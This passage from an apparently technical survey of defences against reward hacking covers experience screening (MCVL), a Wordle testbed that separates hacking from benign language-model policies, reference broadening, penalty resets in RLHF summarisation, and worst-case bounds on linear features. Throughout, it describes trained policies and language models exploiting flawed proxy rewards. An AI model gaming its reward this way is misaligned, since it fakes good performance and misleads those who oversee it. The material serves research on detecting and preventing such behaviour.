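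The method guarantees that if both policies' estimated returns are within $\epsilon$ of their true returns, the program never accepts an experience that lowers true return by more than $2\epsilon$ and never rejects one that raises it by more than $2\epsilon$. With an exact model of the environment and the settings used in most of the gridworlds, $\epsilon$ is about 15.7 times the largest error in predicted reward plus 0.21 times the largest error in long-run value. An error of 0.05 in reward alone adds about 0.8 to $\epsilon$, on a scale where the highest possible return is 20.

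These errors have to be small for unfamiliar behaviour too. An occupancy penalty excludes anything the reference policy never does, while MCVL relies on a network to predict the value of such behaviour, and that prediction can fail. When Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors shown in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, a purely visual change, MCVL detected hacking less consistently.

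The tests of MCVL covered the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each. Ordinary training hacked the proxy, while MCVL ended with true performance comparable to training on the true reward in all seven. This is much better than the feasibility table suggests for occupancy penalties, but the table ranks fixed policies, while the MCVL results come from actual training. In Tomato Watering, MCVL also had an advantage that an occupancy penalty would lack, because it used a model of the environment that tracked the real state of the tomatoes and ignored the bucket's illusion.

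Much of the benefit seems to come from the clean starting data. Opryshko and colleagues also dropped the screening and trained the policy on the predictions of a reward network frozen after its initial training. This simpler method matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including Rocks and Diamonds, where no coefficient had passed the feasibility test. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten seeds did worse than the worst seed trained on the true reward, while MCVL still did well.

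The clean data is also the hardest requirement to meet. Without it, MCVL hacked the proxy as much as ordinary training did. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in the safe variant were enough for every seed, but building a variant without the exploit requires knowing what the exploit is. The robot tasks needed no such variant because random behaviour almost never triggered their exploits. If the reward network has already learned to value a flawed reward, as it might in a boat-racing game that rewards collecting boosts instead of finishing, the screening will not reject policies that exploit that reward.

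Screening made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. The longest runs, for a simulated cheetah, went from 65 minutes per seed to 272. Nearly all the experiments used the real environment to compare the two policies, which is possible in a simulator but not in most deployments. A learned model of the environment was tried only in Box Moving, where it worked.

In MCVL, discarding suspicious experiences worked better than keeping them with a large negative reward, because the negative rewards also prevented the copied networks from learning the hack that the comparison was meant to reveal. This may not apply to other methods. In *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking in coding tasks, penalties reduced hacking more than screening did, although penalties based on an inaccurate monitor hurt coding performance more.

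### Benign and harmful departures in a word game

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an exploratory study, offers a small piece of evidence on how often real improvements are as far from the reference as hacks. In it, a language model with half a billion parameters plays Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word from coloured clues, with a list of 156 words. The true score rewards solving games quickly, and the flawed proxy gives too much credit for letters in the wrong position.

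The study recorded 2,000 games by a trusted policy that made 15% of its guesses at random, then reweighted them to resemble games played by each new policy. The effective sample size is the fraction of the games that still count after reweighting. With enough data it equals $1/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence over whole games, so the table also includes the divergence implied by each effective sample size.

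| New policy | Effective sample size | Implied chi-squared divergence | Guesses the trusted policy almost never makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | 0.64 | 0.6 | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed proxy without hacking | 0.48 | 1.1 | 2% |
| Worse on both scores | 0.12 | 7 | 12% |
| Better on both scores | 0.03 | 32 | 1% |
| Three hacking policies | 0.00 | Above 200 | 15–16% |

The policy that improved on both scores roughly doubled the trusted policy's true score, but it was further from the trusted policy than the one that got worse on both. A limit on divergence that allowed the improvement would have allowed the deterioration too. The hacks were further away still, though estimates at that distance are unreliable. The study also matched one hack with a benign policy whose weights had a similar variance, which is another estimate of chi-squared divergence, but the hack was still further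 away when measured by effective sample size. None of the six statistics compared for this pair met the study's preset criterion for detecting hacking specifically.

The share of guesses that the trusted policy almost never makes separated benign policies from harmful ones better. It was at most 5% for the benign policies and at least 12% for the harmful ones. The large improvement came from choosing more often among words that were already plausible under the trusted policy, while the hacks used words that had almost no probability under it.

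Each of these figures comes from a single seed. The hacks are also artificial, because seven attempts to produce one by reinforcement learning failed and the study instead trained the model to imitate a scripted player that exploited the proxy. All three hacks exploit the same flaw. The study did not construct a hack that uses only plausible words or a good policy that prefers unusual ones, and either would break the pattern.

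## Raising the limit with a better reference or a narrower set of possible rewards

The occupancy penalty on an improvement is large when the reference policy rarely does anything similar. A designer can reduce the penalty by broadening the reference policy, or by replacing it with a better one as training goes on. The designer can also assume more about the true reward, so that the same departure from the reference carries less risk. Each option means worse starting performance, more labelling or less protection.

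### Adding random moves or demonstrators

The simplest way to broaden a reference policy is to make some of its moves random. With five possible moves, a 10% chance of a random move gives every move a probability of at least 2%. For a single choice, a policy that always takes a move the original reference never took then has a chi-squared divergence of at most 49 from the broadened reference, instead of infinity. The benefit fades quickly over longer sequences, because three particular moves in a row come up at random only once in 125,000 attempts.

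Random moves also make the reference policy a worse starting point. The noisy tomato-watering reference of Laidlaw and colleagues scored roughly 30% less than a policy trained on the true reward. If the reference was about as good as that policy before they added the noise, anyone who deployed the noisy version would have lost roughly 30% of the reward because of the noise.

Adding demonstrators works better for long sequences. If a share $w$ of the reference's runs come from one demonstrator, the reference's occupancy of each state-action pair is at least $w$ times that demonstrator's. The demonstrator's chi-squared divergence from the reference is therefore at most $1/w - 1$. With ten equally weighted demonstrators, this bound is 9 for each of them, however many steps their strategies take. A network that imitates the mixture perfectly has the same bound, because policies and occupancy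 measures correspond one to one.

The mixture's return is the average of the demonstrators' returns, so weak demonstrators lower the starting point. They also lower the threshold for reward hacking, and a policy that just copies the best demonstrator then counts as an improvement. The pandemic reference imitates such a mixture, but Laidlaw and colleagues used only one reference per environment, so their results don't show how much the mixture's breadth helped.

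A broader reference can also bring hacks inside the support. Suppose that under the original reference both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. The designer then adds behaviour that spends 1% of the time exploiting a flaw, where the proxy reward is 10 and the true reward is −3. Exploiting the flaw all the time now has a divergence of 99 instead of infinity. The correlation falls to 0.41, and the theoretical penalty coefficient, $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, rises from 0.44 to 1.29. The penalty for exploiting the flaw all the time is then 12.8, which exceeds the proxy gain of 9.9. If the designer kept the old coefficient, the penalty would be only 4.3 and training would favour the hack. The designer therefore has to measure $r$ again, and the larger coefficient also penalises real improvements more heavily.

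### Making the trained policy the new reference

A designer can also train a policy, make it the new reference and repeat, instead of broadening the reference in advance. If each round limits the chi-squared divergence to 1, the probability of an action, including a hack, can rise from 1% to 11%, 42%, 92% and then 100% in four rounds. Reaching 100% in one round would require a limit of 99. Repeating can't introduce anything that the first reference never does, because each policy stays within the support of the one before.

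For KL penalties, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives what repeated resets should achieve. The optimal policy in one round multiplies the reference's probability of each response by $e^{R/\lambda}$, where $R$ is the proxy reward, and then rescales. After $k$ rounds, the factor is

$$\left(e^{R/\lambda}\right)^k = e^{R/(\lambda/k)}$$

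which is the factor for a single run with a penalty $k$ times weaker. If every round reached its optimum, resets would just be a slow way of weakening the penalty. The square-root chi-squared penalty has no such equivalence. In the case with one state and two actions, a penalty strong enough to prevent any change in the first round leaves the reference as it was, so later rounds change nothing either.

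The paper tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward and labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries. The researchers trained a smaller reward model on these labels to serve as the proxy. They then trained language models with a KL penalty towards either a fixed reference or one that they replaced every 200 gradient steps. For the smaller Pythia model, they tried KL coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08 without resets and from 0.2 to 0.4 with them. The table shows how often the true reward model preferred the trained model's summary to the dataset's own.

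| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added between 8 and 16 percentage points for three of the models and nothing for the fourth. To test the equivalence, the researchers compared resets with a coefficient of 0.3 to a fixed reference with a coefficient of 0.06, which is five times weaker. After 1,200 steps, when the two should have matched, their proxy rewards were similar but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. No weaker fixed penalty matched the resets. Shrinking the coefficient to $\lambda/i$ in round $i$ worked better than keeping it constant, but not as well as resets.

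The researchers think resets help because they lead training to flatter regions, where small changes to the model's parameters barely affect the proxy reward. In each round, the gradient of the proxy reward first jumps and the reward climbs quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the proxy predicts the true model's preferences more accurately. The next round therefore starts from a policy whose outputs the proxy scores more accurately, and the new penalty keeps training near it. Each round must continue well after the reward stops rising, so resets take many more gradient steps. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have, and it doesn't rule out a flat region where the proxy is wrong.

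Resets helped less on a dataset of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The win rate was 17.4% with resets and 16.9% with a fixed reference for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 27.1% and 27.6% for one with 1.5 billion, and 49.2% and 52.8% for one with 3 billion. The researchers repeated the whole process twice more for the 1.5-billion model, and resets beat the fixed reference only in the run with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 38.5%. This suggests that resets work best when the reward model is already accurate. Penalising the size of the gradient directly, with no reference policy, did better than resets at all three sizes in the main comparison.

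All of these experiments used KL penalties on single responses, where action and occupancy divergences are equal. They don't show how resets would work with chi-squared divergence, or in environments such as traffic and glucose, where the two divergences differ.

### Measuring the correlation again

The guarantee compares a trained policy with the reference under which the designer measured $r$. After a reset, the old $r$ no longer describes the current reference and is probably too high, because training increases the time spent wherever the proxy reward is high, including places where it is high by mistake. If the first round raised the time spent on the flaw in the earlier example to 1%, the second round would start with a correlation of 0.41, and the old coefficient would allow the full hack. The guaranteed gains add up if the designer measures $r$ in every round and the bound is positive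 each time.

Liu and colleagues suggest labelling a sample of the reference's state-action pairs with the true reward and using Fisher's z-transformation, a standard method, to calculate a confidence interval for $r$. They then suggest training with the lower end of the interval. For a sample correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.86 with 100 labels and from 0.78 to 0.82 with 1,000. These intervals assume independent samples and roughly normal rewards, so they can miss rare flaws. If a flaw takes up 1% of the reference's time, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 labelled samples will include it. In the summarisation experiments, the larger reward model could supply new labels at any time, but a designer without access to the true reward would have to pay for human judgements after every reset.

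### Assuming known features

Liu and colleagues also propose narrowing the set of possible true rewards. Their general method trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. That reward can take a separate value for every state-action pair, so it can be lowest for the pairs that the trained policy visits more often than the reference policy does. Their linear variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and headway in traffic, with unknown but non-negative weights. A worst-case reward can then differ from the proxy only in its weights.

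To see how much this helps, rescale and combine the features so that under the reference they are uncorrelated, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Let $m_i$ be the change in the average of feature $i$ when the trained policy replaces the reference, and let $G$ be the proxy gain in standard deviations. If the proxy is also a weighted sum of these features, the true gain, again in standard deviations, is at least

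$$r\,G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i m_i^2-G^2}$$

The linear bound is the general bound with $\sum_i m_i^2$ in place of the chi-squared divergence. The sum never exceeds the divergence, and it can be much smaller because a policy can visit unusual state-action pairs without changing the average features much. With $r = 0.8$, $G = 1$ and a divergence of 9, the general bound is −0.90, but the linear bound is +0.38 if the sum is 1.5. Excluding negative weights can raise the bound further and never lowers it.

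Known features also relax the support condition, at least in principle, because they determine a reward even for pairs that the reference never visits. Like the screening of new experiences in MCVL, this relies on knowing something about unfamiliar behaviour. However, each feature has to vary under the reference, because the correlation does not constrain the weight of a feature that is constant there.

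The next table shows the worst-case return of each policy, in standard deviations, over all weighted sums with the assumed correlation. Zero is the reference policy's return, so a policy with a positive number is guaranteed to improve on it. During training, the linear variant used only the proxy's features, which don't include commute time in traffic or political cost in the pandemic.

| | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true reward's features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true reward's features |
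|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| General method | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear variant | +0.20 | −0.12 | +0.65 | −0.17 |

Only the linear variant guaranteed an improvement, and only when its assumption about the features was correct. With the true reward's features, its worst case was below zero in both environments, and in traffic it was worse than the general method's. The linear variant was also far more vulnerable to rewards that are not weighted sums of features. In traffic, its worst case over all correlated rewards was about −11,900, compared with −268 for the general method.

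On the true reward, the linear variant gained about 30% more than the general method in traffic and twice as much in the pandemic.

| True reward | Traffic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 |
| General method | −750 | −11.01 |
| Linear variant | −675 | −9.90 |

The pandemic result also shows how much an unknown feature can reduce a policy's true return. The reference policy's proxy and true returns were both −12.01, so it incurred no political cost. The linear policy raised the proxy return to −5.93 but incurred a political cost of about 4, which cancelled nearly two thirds of the gain. Because the reference policy incurred no political cost, any improvement on its true return in this environment must come from terms that the proxy includes.

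Liu and colleagues could use the linear variant in only two of their five environments. The glucose and language model rewards each have a single feature, and the tomato reward has no natural features. The glucose simulator reports many health measures, but choosing among them requires medical knowledge. The variant's computing time also grows with the cube of the number of features. Common approximations drop the combinations of features that vary least under the reference. The data constrains the weights of those combinations least, so dropping them can badly distort the worst case.

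The worst-case weights can also help a designer find flaws. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the linear pandemic policy with the true reward's features, the worst-case reward put by far the most weight on political cost. A designer who had listed political cost as a possible feature would have learned that the policy could do badly on it.

### A more accurate proxy

A higher correlation $r$ lets a policy move further from the reference before the guarantee fails. For a proxy gain of half a standard deviation, the general bound stays positive up to a chi-squared divergence of 1.3 when $r$ is 0.9 and 5.1 when it is 0.975. For a learned reward, a mean squared error of 10% of the true reward's variance is enough to ensure the first correlation, and 2.5% is enough for the second. Cutting the error to a quarter allows about four times the divergence, which at most doubles the largest possible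 gain.

In their language-model experiment, Liu and colleagues also tried to improve the proxy with an ensemble of reward models. The ensemble alone raised true reward from the reference's 15.97 to 16.12, while ORPO reached 16.51 with a single reward model. A designer can combine the two approaches by using an ensemble as the proxy in a penalised objective.

Making the proxy more accurate on the reference's own behaviour doesn't reveal flaws that appear only in other behaviour. If political cost can't be negative, it was zero at every step of the pandemic reference's behaviour, and the proxy matched the true reward exactly there. Yet training on this proxy without a penalty led to severe reward hacking. More data from the same reference would not have exposed the missing cost. Adding a demonstrator who sometimes chose politically costly lockdowns would have exposed it, but would also have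 lowered the reference's return.
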